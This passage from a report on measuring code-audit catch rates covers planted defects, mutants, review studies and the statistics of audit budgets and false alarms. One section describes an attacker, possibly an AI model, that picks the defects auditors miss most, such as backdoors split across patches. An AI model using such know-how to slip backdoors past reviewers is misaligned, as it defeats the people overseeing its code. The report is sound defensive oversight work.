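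| McAleese and colleagues: short AI-written programs | Written by contractors | All | Review the code | About 50 minutes | Roughly 25% |
| Tufano and colleagues: small programs | Written or adapted by researchers | All | Review the code | About 37 minutes | 50% |
| Wu and Lu: Linux kernel patches | Written by researchers | Unknown | Nothing | First reply after 4½ hours to 6 days | Unknown (three patches) |
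| Buser and colleagues: covert airport tests | Real items hidden by testers | Very few | Tests happen, unannounced | Seconds | 79% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005: pictures | Tools | 50% | Look for tools | Seconds | 93% |
| The same task | Tools | 1% | Look for tools | Seconds | 70% |

We can't compare most of these rates. Tufano's developers found about twice the share that OpenAI's contractors did, but they weren't necessarily better reviewers. Most of Tufano's issues were badly organised or documented code, whereas OpenAI's bugs were subtle and an AI critic had often missed them. The airport's 79% comes from people looking for a few familiar kinds of object, so we can't use it to estimate how well an engineer follows the logic of a program.

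The code experiments could either overstate or understate everyday catch rates. Using only bad items probably raised the rates, as did telling some participants to focus on security. But the participants were reading unfamiliar code they had no stake in, which probably lowered the rates.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, such as the rise from 3% to 46% in the 2022 experiment, where only the instructions differed. A company testing its own auditors should likewise change one thing at a time.

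The source of the defects also affects the rate. A company can write defects by hand, generate them automatically, put back old ones, or use agents' patches that passed their tests but turned out to be wrong.

### Defects written by hand

People who write defects for a test find it hard to judge how difficult those defects are to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared hand-written, automatically generated and real faults, using test suites instead of human reviewers. A test suite is a set of automated tests that each run a program and check the result.

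The researchers ran thousands of random suites of 100 tests each on eight programs. One, a European Space Agency program called Space, had 38 real faults that developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven had faults that people had written to be as realistic as possible. The researchers also made mutants of all eight programs. A mutant is a copy with one small automatic change, such as a different arithmetic operator or a deleted statement.

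| | Mutants detected (average) | Other faults detected (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Space, with real faults | 75% | 77% |
| Seven programs with hand-written faults | 90% to 99% | 63% to 93% |

In the program Space, mutants were about as easy to detect as real faults. In the other programs, hand-written faults were harder to detect than mutants. The same tests detected nearly all the mutants, so weak tests don't explain the difference. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-written faults were harder to detect than real ones.

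The way people selected those faults probably explains much of the difference. The creators discarded about 38% of the candidates because too many tests detected them, and 18% because too few did. A company that discards planted defects for being too easy to catch is likewise partly choosing its own catch rate. The evidence is also limited, because only one program, Space, had real faults, and it was more than ten times as long as any of the others.

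### Automatic mutations

Mutants take almost no effort to make, so a company could generate the hundreds of defects needed for a precise estimate. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined how well mutants represent 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also detected at least one mutant that the existing tests had missed. Test suites that detected more mutants were more likely to detect real faults.

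The other 95 real faults had no such mutant. Mutants made with better rules could have represented 32 of them, including one in which a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. The researchers found no obvious rule for the remaining 63. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes other comparisons, which gave conflicting results on whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults.

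All these experiments measured test suites, which don't find faults the way people do. A test that checks a total will detect a wrong operator even if the code looks natural, but a person reading the code may miss it. Mutants could therefore affect a program the way real faults do and still be much easier for an auditor to notice.

Automated tools can also find injected bugs much more easily than real ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested eight fuzzers, which look for crashes by running a program on many altered inputs. Across 16 test programs, the fuzzers found about 85% of 978 injected bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones, despite more than 80 years of computing time. The injected bugs tended to be close to the code that ordinary inputs run. Injection tools often choose locations by tracing a program as it processes a sample input, so they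 can't put bugs in code that the input never reaches. Engineers who plant defects only in code they know well could introduce a similar bias.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides evidence from a setting closer to an audit, although the reviewers were AI models and the code described computer hardware. Twelve models each read 42 designs in two versions, one with a planted mutation and one with a real bug, usually made by an AI code generator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutation in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Someone who relied on the mutations would therefore expect only about a third as many missed bugs as there were, even though the catch rates of 94.4% and 98.2% look similar.

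All 504 results in each group came from the same 42 designs, so the difference is less certain than it would be with 504 independent results. Still, ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mutants. Mahmud suggests that a mutation changes one visible symbol, while an AI's bug is in code generated to look right. If so, mutants may be particularly poor substitutes for coding agents' mistakes.

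### Past defects put back

Old defects are real, but those that reviewers caught before merging are, on average, too easy to find, like the naturally occurring bugs in OpenAI's data. Defects that got past review and surfaced later tend to be too hard.

The size of that bias depends on how much defects differ in difficulty. Let *p* be the average catch rate and *v* its variance between defects. If a defect has a catch rate of *r*, the chance that one auditor misses it and a second catches it is (1 − *r*)*r*. The average of this over all defects is *p* − *p*² − *v*, and dividing by the share that the first auditor misses gives

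catch rate on defects that somebody has already missed = *p* − *v*/(1 − *p*)

In the earlier example of half easy and half hard defects, *p* was 0.5 and *v* was 0.16. Auditors would catch 18% of previously missed defects and 82% of previously caught ones, although their true average is 50%.

A company that has both kinds can combine them. If auditors now catch a share *A* of the previously caught defects and *B* of the previously missed ones, their overall rate is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. Setting this equal to *p* gives

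*p* = *B* / (1 − *A* + *B*)

With 82% and 18%, the estimate is 0.18 / 0.36 = 50%, which is the correct value. The method works only if reviewing hasn't changed and the missed defects in the test are typical of all missed defects. In practice, the hardest defects may never be found. If *B* were 30% for that reason, the estimate would rise to 63%.

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) built a test from vulnerabilities that had reached Airbnb's production code. They started with confirmed reports from outside researchers, hired security testers and Airbnb's own engineers. An AI tool compared each fix with the code's history and suggested which pull request had introduced the flaw, and one of the two researchers checked the suggestion. This produced 40 pull requests known to have introduced a vulnerability.

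Three AI models reviewed them without being told about the flaws. GPT-5.5 found 52.5%, Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. GPT-5.5 later reached 57.5% with revised instructions, but another AI had written the revisions after seeing which flaws GPT-5.5 missed, and the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

The rates depended on the task even when the defects were real. When the models searched whole repositories for a largely overlapping set of vulnerabilities, Sonnet found 71% of them. Its instructions for pull requests had been to miss a theoretical problem rather than report a doubtful one, whereas its instructions for repositories were to search thoroughly.

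The dataset also reflects how people found the flaws. Authorisation flaws, which let people do things they shouldn't be allowed to, were so common in the reports that the researchers sampled them separately. They left out flaws they couldn't trace to a single pull request. Flaws are hard to trace in general, and the last change to the vulnerable line is often not the one that introduced the flaw. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes a dataset for which researchers traced flaws in 205 open-source projects to their origins by hand, using each project's history.

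Reviewers may also remember old defects. Shen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to reproduce official fixes for Django from descriptions of the problems alone. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the descriptions didn't contain, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. Remembering a fix didn't obviously help it review patches. When its reviews relied on memory of the fix, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise, although those patches may have been harder to judge. Human auditors who worked on the original fix shouldn't audit a planted copy of the defect.

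### Agents' patches that passed their tests

Coding agents are another source of defects, because some of their patches pass the available tests but are still wrong. Nobody has to invent these defects, and the tests have already filtered out the obvious ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to find them in a standard benchmark of programming problems. The method first adds tests for code that a patch affects but the existing tests don't cover. It then creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds new tests that those patches fail.

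In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Earlier studies estimated a lower share of wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites estimates of 7.8% and 12.75%, for different sets of agents.

However, a stronger test can reject a sound patch if it demands details that only the official fix contains. SWE-ABS found and revised such tests in 53 of the 500 problems before counting the rejections. Shen and colleagues still changed 11 of their 90 labels after rechecking them, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

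Such errors can greatly affect the measured rate. At high effort, Opus rejected 55% of the patches labelled wrong. If a fifth of those patches were actually sound, it would have rejected 67% of the truly wrong ones. In Mahmud's benchmark, half of the missed "bugs" came from six designs that worked correctly and had failed only because of simulator quirks.

These patches are probably the best source for measuring how well auditors catch agents' honest mistakes, provided that an engineer confirms every defect. Old defects are a useful addition because they include flaws that no test detected. Neither source contains many backdoors, so a company worried about them also needs people to write some. Mutants are better for evaluating tests than for measuring auditors.

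### What Chromium OS reviewers caught and missed

Even realistic planted defects will give the wrong average catch rate if they are of the wrong kinds. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared two groups of code reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system: 516 in which a reviewer had pointed out a security defect, and 374 in which reviewers had approved a change that introduced one.

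| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (timing error between parallel processes) | 73 | 10 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to check that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

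Reviewers usually caught defects that were visible in a few lines, such as a call to a function known to be unsafe. They more often missed defects that required running the code or understanding distant parts of it. This fits the vacation-system experiment, in which most reviewers missed an unchecked quantity.

The shares in the table are not catch rates, because the researchers collected catches and misses differently. They found catches by searching review comments for 105 security-related keywords, and misses by tracing 239 fixed security bugs back to the changes that had introduced them. If they found every catch but only a fifth of the misses, reviewers would have caught 73 of 123 race conditions (59%) instead of 73 of 83 (88%), and 8 of 298 access control flaws (3%) instead of 8 of 66 (12%).

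The comparison between kinds of defect is more reliable than the catch rates. If the same fraction of misses came to light for both kinds, the odds of catching a race condition were about 53 times those of catching an access control flaw, whether the researchers found a fifth of the misses or all of them. If automated testing after merging exposes a larger share of the misses for one kind, that kind will look harder for reviewers to catch than it is.

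The surrounding patch also mattered. The number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers missed a defect. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects in patches that fixed bugs. Surprisingly, those who had done more reviews were less likely to catch defects. A company that plants all its defects in small, self-contained patches may therefore overstate its catch rate, even if the mix of defects is right.

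### Correcting for the mix

If a company knows the catch rate for each kind of defect, it can calculate the average for any mix. Let *p*ᵢ be the catch rate for kind *i* and *w*ᵢ the share of real defects of that kind. Then

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose auditors catch 80% of simple defects and 20% of subtle ones. In a test where 80% of the planted defects are simple, they will catch 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of them. If only 30% of real defects are simple, the same auditors will catch 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of those.

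Automatic mutations could easily produce such a gap. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutations may include too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms or data structures. The mix of real defects can also change over time. If a new agent fixes more of its own simple mistakes, so that simple ones fall to 10% of the defects in its patches, the catch rate will drop from 38% to 26% even though the auditors are as good as before.

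Reweighting makes the result less precise if the test had few defects of the kind that gets the most weight. With 32 simple plants and eight subtle ones, the corrected rate of 38% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, because the eight subtle plants account for 70% of the weight. With 12 simple plants and 28 subtle ones, the margin would be about 12 points.

The company also has to estimate the real mix of defects, and its log of catches overrepresents simple ones. In this example, simple defects make up 30% of real defects but 63% of those that auditors catch. Dividing the number of catches of each type by the catch rate for that type corrects for this, as in the 1970s estimates for errors sorted by difficulty. Catches of 63 simple defects and 37 subtle ones imply about 79 simple defects and 185 subtle ones, so simple defects are again 30% of the total. With only six catches,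 as in the earlier log, the company would learn very little about the mix and could say only that the catch rate is between 20% and 80%.

All this assumes that planted and real defects of the same kind are equally hard to find. Two access control flaws can differ in difficulty, for example if one is a missing line of code and the other involves five services.

### When the author chooses the defect

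An average catch rate is useful when defects arise by accident, because the mix of defects doesn't depend on what auditors are good at. But a person or AI model that can predict what auditors will miss can deliberately insert the kind of backdoor they are worst at finding. If auditors catch 80% of simple defects and 20% of subtle ones, the relevant catch rate against this attacker is 20%, however common simple defects are in ordinary work.

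Raising the average catch rate may not help at all against an attacker who plants subtle defects. If training raises the catch rate on simple defects from 80% to 100%, the score on a test with 80% simple defects rises from 68% to 84%, but auditors still catch only 20% of the attacker's subtle defects. Training auditors to find subtle defects would help more, even if such defects were rare among honest mistakes.

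Even without the company's test results, the attacker can use published studies, like the one of Chromium OS, that suggest which defects reviewers miss. The attacker can also choose how the patch looks. In the Airbnb test, Opus 4.7 opened no files on 12 of the 40 pull requests. This happened mainly on small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new setting. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI judge was only 55.4% accurate on security patches designed to deceive it.

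Finding which kind of defect auditors miss most often takes more planted defects than measuring their average catch rate. Suppose a company plants 10 defects of each of 10 kinds, and auditors have a 60% chance of catching any defect, whatever its kind. There is still an 84% probability that they will catch four or fewer of the 10 defects in at least one kind. The company should therefore test the kinds with the lowest catch rates again, using new planted defects, before concluding that auditors are bad at catching them.

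The catch rate for each kind of defect is an average, so an attacker can still choose the example of that kind that is hardest to catch. The company could ask a skilled security team to try to get defects past its auditors. This is more informative than sampling typical defects, though a more capable attacker might still do better.

A kind of defect that the company has never planted has no measured catch rate, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. One example is a vulnerability spread over several patches. One patch might add unsafe code behind a switch that is off, and another might turn the switch on weeks later. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri excluded such cases because no single change was enough to cause the vulnerability. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) collects them. It examined 30 serious Python vulnerabilities that looked likely to have come from several changes, and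 confirmed 23.

A company could plant whole sequences like these and count a catch if any auditor stops one of the patches because of the vulnerability. Until it does, it won't know its catch rate for this kind of attack, even if its auditors score perfectly on single patches.

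## What a measured catch rate does to a review budget

A company has 1,000 patches waiting to merge, 10 of them bad, and time for 200 audits. It chooses the 200 at random, so on average two of the bad patches get an audit. Perfect auditors would stop every bad patch they audited, which gives them about an 89% chance of stopping at least one.

If auditors review a random 20% of patches and catch 40% of the bad ones they review, each bad patch has an 8% chance of being stopped. With ten bad patches, the auditors stop 0.8 on average, and the chance of stopping at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

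In general, for *N* patches, of which *B* are bad, and *n* audits,

expected number of bad patches stopped = *B* × *np*/*N*

chance of stopping at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *np*/*N*)^*B*

The protection that audits give depends on the number of audits, *n*, and the catch rate, *p*, only through their product, *np*. At a 40% catch rate, 200 audits give the same protection as 80 perfect ones, and it takes 500 audits to match 200 perfect ones. At fifteen minutes per audit, those 500 audits take 125 hours instead of 50.

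Extra audits also can't make up for every miss. If the company audits all 1,000 patches once, which takes 250 hours, auditors still miss an average of six of the 10 bad ones.

Vets have long planned their surveys this way, because tests for animal diseases also miss cases. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service, uses a formula with the detection probability built in. For a confidence level *c*, the number of tests is

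*n* = [1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*B*)] × [*N* − (*Bp* − 1)/2] / *p*

In one of the service's examples, 10 of 1,000 animals are infected and the test detects 86% of infections. Finding at least one with 95% confidence takes 300 tests. The same formula gives the number of audits for 10 bad patches among 1,000:

| Catch rate | Audits for a 95% chance of stopping at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 258 |
| 86% | 300 |
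| 60% | 431 |
| 40% | 647 |
| 25% | More than 1,000 |

Below a catch rate of about 26%, even auditing every patch once doesn't give a 95% chance of catching at least one bad patch. That target is modest for a company with 50 such releases a year, because its auditors would still miss every bad patch in two or three of them.

### A published audit budget, recomputed

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a different kind of audit for leading AI companies. Auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who aren't allowed to use AI to produce their answers. If the team can't explain the work, the company has to pause any release that depends on it. The arithmetic of sampling is the same, although these audits test people's understanding rather than patches.

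According to the proposal, if a quarter of cases fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of detecting at least one failure. The stated assumptions are that auditors select cases at random and that failures are independent. The calculation doesn't account for auditors who pass teams that should have failed.

AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance*, a reference sheet for animal health surveys, gives the version with that term. If a share *r* of cases are failures, the chance of detecting at least one is

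1 − (1 − *rp*)ⁿ

With *r* at 25% and *p* at 100%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of detecting a failure, as the proposal says. With *p* at 50%, the company needs 35. If it carried out only 17, its chance would be about 90%. The next table shows the proposal's recalculated budgets for 99% detection.

| Share of cases that are failures | Perfect auditors | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
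| 5% | 90 | 182 | 367 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 | 182 |
| 25% | 17 | 35 | 72 |

The original numbers are also correct if "failure rate" means the share of audits that end in a failing grade, since that share already excludes the failures auditors miss. But then a failure rate of 25% could mean that half the teams don't understand their work and auditors catch half of those teams.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a failure if 10% of cases fail. They expect it to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. If auditors caught only half the failures they reviewed, the same pilot would have a 68% chance of detecting one. Getting back to 90% would take 45 audits and roughly 2,000 hours.

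Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot that finds no problems could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audits are ineffective. They plan to check whether two auditors agree at least 90% of the time, but two auditors who passed every team would also meet that threshold. A more direct test would be to have some engineers present work they had only skimmed and count how often the auditors noticed.

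### A second audit or another patch

A second audit can catch a bad patch that the first one missed, so a company has to choose between auditing one patch again and auditing another for the first time.

Let *r*₁ be the chance that the first patch is bad and *r*₂ the chance that the second one is. A first audit of the second patch stops a bad patch with probability *r*₂*p*. A second audit of the first patch adds a catch only if the patch is bad, the first auditor misses the defect and the second auditor catches it. If the auditors' misses are independent, the probability of all three is *r*₁(1 − *p*)*p*. Dividing both by *p* shows that the second audit is better when

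*r*₁(1 − *p*) > *r*₂

At a catch rate of 40%, a patch deserves a second audit before another patch gets its first if it is at least 1.7 times as likely to be bad as the other patch. It has to be at least 2.5 times as likely at a catch rate of 60%, and 10 times at 90%. If a defect would do more damage in one patch than in the other, the company can multiply each patch's *r* by the damage a defect in that patch would do.

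The catch rate can reverse the best use of a review budget. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patches change sensitive code, such as password handling. Five of the 10 bad patches are in this group, and the other five are among the remaining 900. The company spends its first 100 audits on the sensitive patches and has 100 left.

| Use of the remaining 100 audits | Extra bad patches stopped, *p* = 40% | Extra bad patches stopped, *p* = 90% |
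|---|---|---|
| Audit the sensitive patches again | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Audit 100 of the other patches | 0.22 | 0.50 |

At a catch rate of 40%, the first round leaves three bad patches among the 100 sensitive ones, so re-auditing them is more than five times as productive as auditing other patches. At 90%, the first round leaves only half a bad patch on average, and auditing other patches is slightly better. A manager who assumed the auditor was perfect would audit other patches in both cases.

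The company can make this choice with a rough estimate of the catch rate. The two options are equally good at a catch rate of 1 − *r*₂/*r*₁, or about 89%. If auditors catch 5 of 10 planted defects, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 24% to 76%, which is entirely below 89% and so favours a second round.

Shared blind spots weaken the case for second audits, because the defects that one auditor misses tend to be hard for the next one too. If *v* is the variance of the catch rate between defects, the chance that one auditor misses a defect and another catches it falls from *p*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *p*) − *v*. The condition becomes

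*r*₁(1 − *p* − *v*/*p*) > *r*₂

In the earlier example of half easy and half hard defects, where *p* was 0.5 and *v* was 0.16, the expression in brackets is 0.18 instead of 0.5. A second audit is then worthwhile only if the patch is at least 5.6 times as likely to be bad as the alternative, rather than twice as likely. The sensitive patches in the table above are nine times as likely to be bad, so a second audit of them would still be worthwhile.

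If the second auditor tends to catch what the first one misses, the covariance between their catch rates replaces *v*. This covariance is negative, so second audits are more worthwhile.

### Longer audits or more audits

A company can also spend its hours on fewer, longer audits. If an audit of *t* minutes has a catch rate of *p*(*t*), an hour of auditing catches as many bad patches, on average, as 60*p*(*t*)/*t* perfect audits. The table illustrates this with made-up catch rates.

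| Minutes per audit | Catch rate | Audits per hour | Equivalent perfect audits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |

Five minutes is too short here because auditors spend most of it working out what the patch is for. Beyond fifteen minutes, doubling the time raises the catch rate but doesn't double it, so the company would stop more bad patches by auditing more patches than by spending longer on each one.

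This changes if there are few patches worth auditing. A company with 50 hours and only 100 sensitive patches can give each one 30 minutes. Suppose one auditor catches 60% of bad patches in the full half hour, or 40% in fifteen minutes. Two auditors reading for fifteen minutes each would together catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, if their misses were independent. That advantage disappears if the covariance between their catch rates reaches 0.04, which is much less than in the example of easy and hard defects. With numbers this close, the company would have to test both arrangements.

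The best audit length also depends on the kind of defect. Suppose auditors catch 2% of well-hidden backdoors in fifteen minutes and 30% in an hour. Four short audits are then equivalent to 0.08 perfect audits, while one long audit, which takes the same time, is equivalent to 0.3. If the company is mainly concerned about an attacker who picks the kind of defect auditors are worst at finding, it should use the catch rates for that kind in all these formulas, and it may end up with fewer, longer audits.

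To measure *p*(*t*), a company could randomly assign planted patches to different time limits. Comparing audits that just happened to be long or short would be misleading, because auditors probably spend longer on patches that are hard to understand.

### What false alarms cost

Assume that auditors catch 60% of bad patches and reject 5% of sound ones, and that 1% of the patches they review are bad. In 1,000 audits, they reject 6 of the 10 bad patches and about 50 of the 990 sound ones, so about 11% of the 56 rejected patches are bad.

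Medical statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. With π for prevalence and *f* for the false alarm rate, the formula given in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* becomes

share of rejected patches that are bad = *p*π / [*p*π + *f*(1 − π)]

The share of rejected patches that are actually bad depends heavily on prevalence. With the same auditors, it would be 57% if 10% of all patches were bad, but only about 1% if one patch in 1,000 was. Auditing can still be useful when this share is low. At a prevalence of 1%, it reduces the share of bad patches among those that merge from 1% to about 0.4%. But engineers who find that nine out of 10 rejections are mistaken may stop taking them seriously.

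False alarms also use up the budget. *Impact of inspection errors on performance measures* describes a factory model that chooses the number of repeat inspections by minimising the combined cost of inspecting, rejecting good items and accepting bad ones. The same reasoning works for patches. If an audit takes fifteen minutes and each false alarm takes up an hour of colleagues' time, an audit uses about 18 minutes on average. A first audit stops a bad patch with probability 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%, so it saves time on average if a bad patch would cause more than 50 hours of work. A second audit stops one with probability 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24%, which raises the threshold to 125 hours. For a third, the threshold is about 310 hours. The second and third thresholds assume that auditors' misses are independent, and would be higher if auditors shared blind spots.

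A false alarm rate also affects how a company should combine several opinions on one patch. With three independent auditors who each have a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the options are:

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 60% | 5% |
| Reject if any of three rejects | 94% | 14% |
| Reject if at least two of three reject | 65% | 0.7% |

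*Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) favours majority decisions in factories, because accepting an item only when every inspector approves it leads to too many rejections unless errors are very rare. For patches, a majority rule with three auditors would triple the cost of auditing and barely raise the catch rate. If each auditor caught only 40% of bad patches, the rule would lower the catch rate to 35%. Letting any auditor stop a patch gives a higher catch rate, and having someone check each complaint keeps that rate while removing most of the false alarms.

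### Working back from rejections to bad patches

A company that knows its auditors' catch rate and false alarm rate can use the share of patches they reject to estimate how many patches are bad. The rejection rate, *R*, is *p*π + *f*(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (*R* − *f*) / (*p* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a rejection rate of 5.55%, it gives 0.0055 / 0.55 = 1%, which is the correct prevalence.

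The estimate is unreliable when bad patches are rare. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be close to zero or several times higher. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's false alarm rate, which an earlier study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

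The same thing happens with patches. Even if the company knew *p* and *f* exactly, 1,000 audits would give a prevalence estimate of 1% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If it had measured *f* on 100 planted sound patches, the standard error would be about 4 points. If auditors rejected 40 of the 1,000 patches, the formula would give a negative prevalence, −1.8%. Either the assumed false alarm rate would be too high, or the auditors would have rejected unusually few patches by chance.

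The correction fails if auditors reject sound patches as often as bad ones, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable as the two rates get closer. For an auditor with a catch rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 15%, an error of one percentage point in the rejection rate would change the estimated prevalence by 20 points.

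False alarm rates also vary with the material. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) applies the correction to human reviews of alarms from an industrial vibration monitoring system. The researchers assumed false alarm rates of 5% to 10% for groups of clear-cut cases and 15% to 30% for a group with many difficult ones. In a blind test of the hardest cases, the rate was 58%. They therefore corrected each group separately and used a range instead of a single value. A company that measured false alarms on simple patches could likewise greatly misjudge the rate for complicated ones.

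For human audits, a better method is to have a second engineer check every rejection. In the example, that is about 56 patches, or 14 hours of work at fifteen minutes each. This removes the false alarms, so the estimated prevalence is the number of confirmed catches divided by *np*. Six confirmed catches in 1,000 audits give 6 / 600, or 1%, as before, but the standard error falls from 1.3 percentage points to about 0.4. Getting the same precision from the rejection rate alone would take about ten times as many audits.

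Checking is less practical when an AI reviewer reads every patch and rejects thousands. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI models that grade other models' answers. Because an AI can grade many answers cheaply, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the items people label to measure its errors. In one example, the AI accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Estimating the share of correct answers with an interval less than 10 percentage points wide then takes about 200 labelled items.

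### Judging a whole release from a sample

The audits described so far protect only the patch being examined. A company can also audit a sample of patches to decide whether to release the whole batch or recheck it. Factories call this acceptance sampling. An inspector examines a random sample, and the factory accepts the batch if the number of defective items in the sample is at or below a fixed limit.

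Maisano and colleagues say that international standards for these plans assume inspectors make no mistakes. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* notes that this assumption simplifies the calculations but ignores considerable evidence that most inspection is prone to error.

The usual way to allow for a single inspector's errors is to replace the true share of defective items with the share the inspector would reject, which is the rejection rate *R* from the prevalence correction. Maisano and colleagues describe this method before developing a different model for several inspectors. Suppose a company audits 50 patches from a large release and accepts the release if auditors reject no more than two. The table shows its chance of accepting the release if 1% of the patches are bad and if 10% are.

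| | 1% of patches bad | 10% of patches bad |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect auditors | 99% | 11% |
| Catch rate 60%, no false alarms | Over 99% | 42% |
| Catch rate 60%, false alarm rate 5% | 47% | 9% |

With perfect auditors, the rule separates the two releases well. If auditors miss 40% of bad patches, the company accepts the worse release almost four times as often. If they also wrongly reject 5% of sound patches, these false alarms bring that acceptance rate back down, but they also make the better release fail more than half the time.

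The company could restore the protection by auditing more patches or lowering the limit, but it needs both error rates to calculate by how much. It would also do better to count only rejections that a second engineer has confirmed. The second row would then apply, where a larger sample is enough to make up for the misses.

### Paying for the measurement

Every planted patch takes up an audit that could have gone to a real one. If a company with 200 audits a month uses 40 for plants, it has 160 left and will stop 20% fewer bad patches that month. If the plants reveal a problem that the company can fix, raising the catch rate from 40% to 50% is enough to break even within a month, because 160 × 0.5 equals 200 × 0.4. The company can also use the result for longer than a month, and 40 plants take up less than 2% of a year's 2,400 audits.

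How many plants a company needs depends on what it wants to know. Choosing between a second round and new patches, as above, might take only 10. Estimating how many bad patches its agents produce takes more, and there is a formula for dividing the audits. Let *k* be the number of plants and *m* the number of real patches audited, and assume that a second engineer checks every rejection. The estimated prevalence is uncertain because there are few real catches and because *p* itself is an estimate. Its variance, relative to the square of the prevalence, is approximately

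1/(*m*π*p*) + (1 − *p*)/(*kp*)

For a fixed total of *m* + *k* audits, this is smallest when

*k*/*m* = √(π(1 − *p*))

With a prevalence of 1% and a catch rate of 60%, the ratio is about 0.063. Out of 1,000 audits, about 60 should be plants and 940 should be real patches. The plants would reduce the expected number of real catches from 6 to about 5.6. If auditors caught 60% of the plants, the interval for the catch rate would be 47% to 71%. With 200 audits a month, the company could use 12 plants a month and have the same measurement after five months, as long as the auditors' performance stayed roughly the same.

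The rarer bad patches are, the smaller the share of plants should be. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the ratio falls to 0.02, because with so few real catches, a more precise catch rate hardly improves the estimate. A company that wants to know *p* for its own sake should plant more.

The formula also treats a plant as taking the same time as any other audit. If writing and checking a plant takes two hours on top of its fifteen-minute audit, each plant takes as long as nine ordinary audits, and the ratio has to be divided by √9, or 3. In 250 hours, the company could then do about 18 plants and 840 real audits. That is too few plants to measure the catch rate well in a single round, so it would help a lot to have defects that take less time to prepare, such as agents' patches that passed their tests but turned out to be wrong.

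Other fields divide their budgets differently because they face different errors. *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen* (Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues, 2022) considers how to divide 1,000 tests for a new disease between surveying the population and checking the test on samples whose status is known. In its example, with a prevalence of 15%, about a third of the tests should go to checking, with at least twice as many of those on uninfected samples as on infected ones. When a disease is rare, most people tested are healthy, so a small error in the false alarm rate affects the estimate more than an error in the detection rate.

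A company that had to rely on unchecked rejections would need many planted sound patches. If it checks every rejection, it needs hardly any, because it can calculate the false alarm rate from ordinary work. Where checking isn't possible, as with a busy AI reviewer, Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample, such as 10 good items and 10 bad ones, and using the error rates to decide how many more of each to label.

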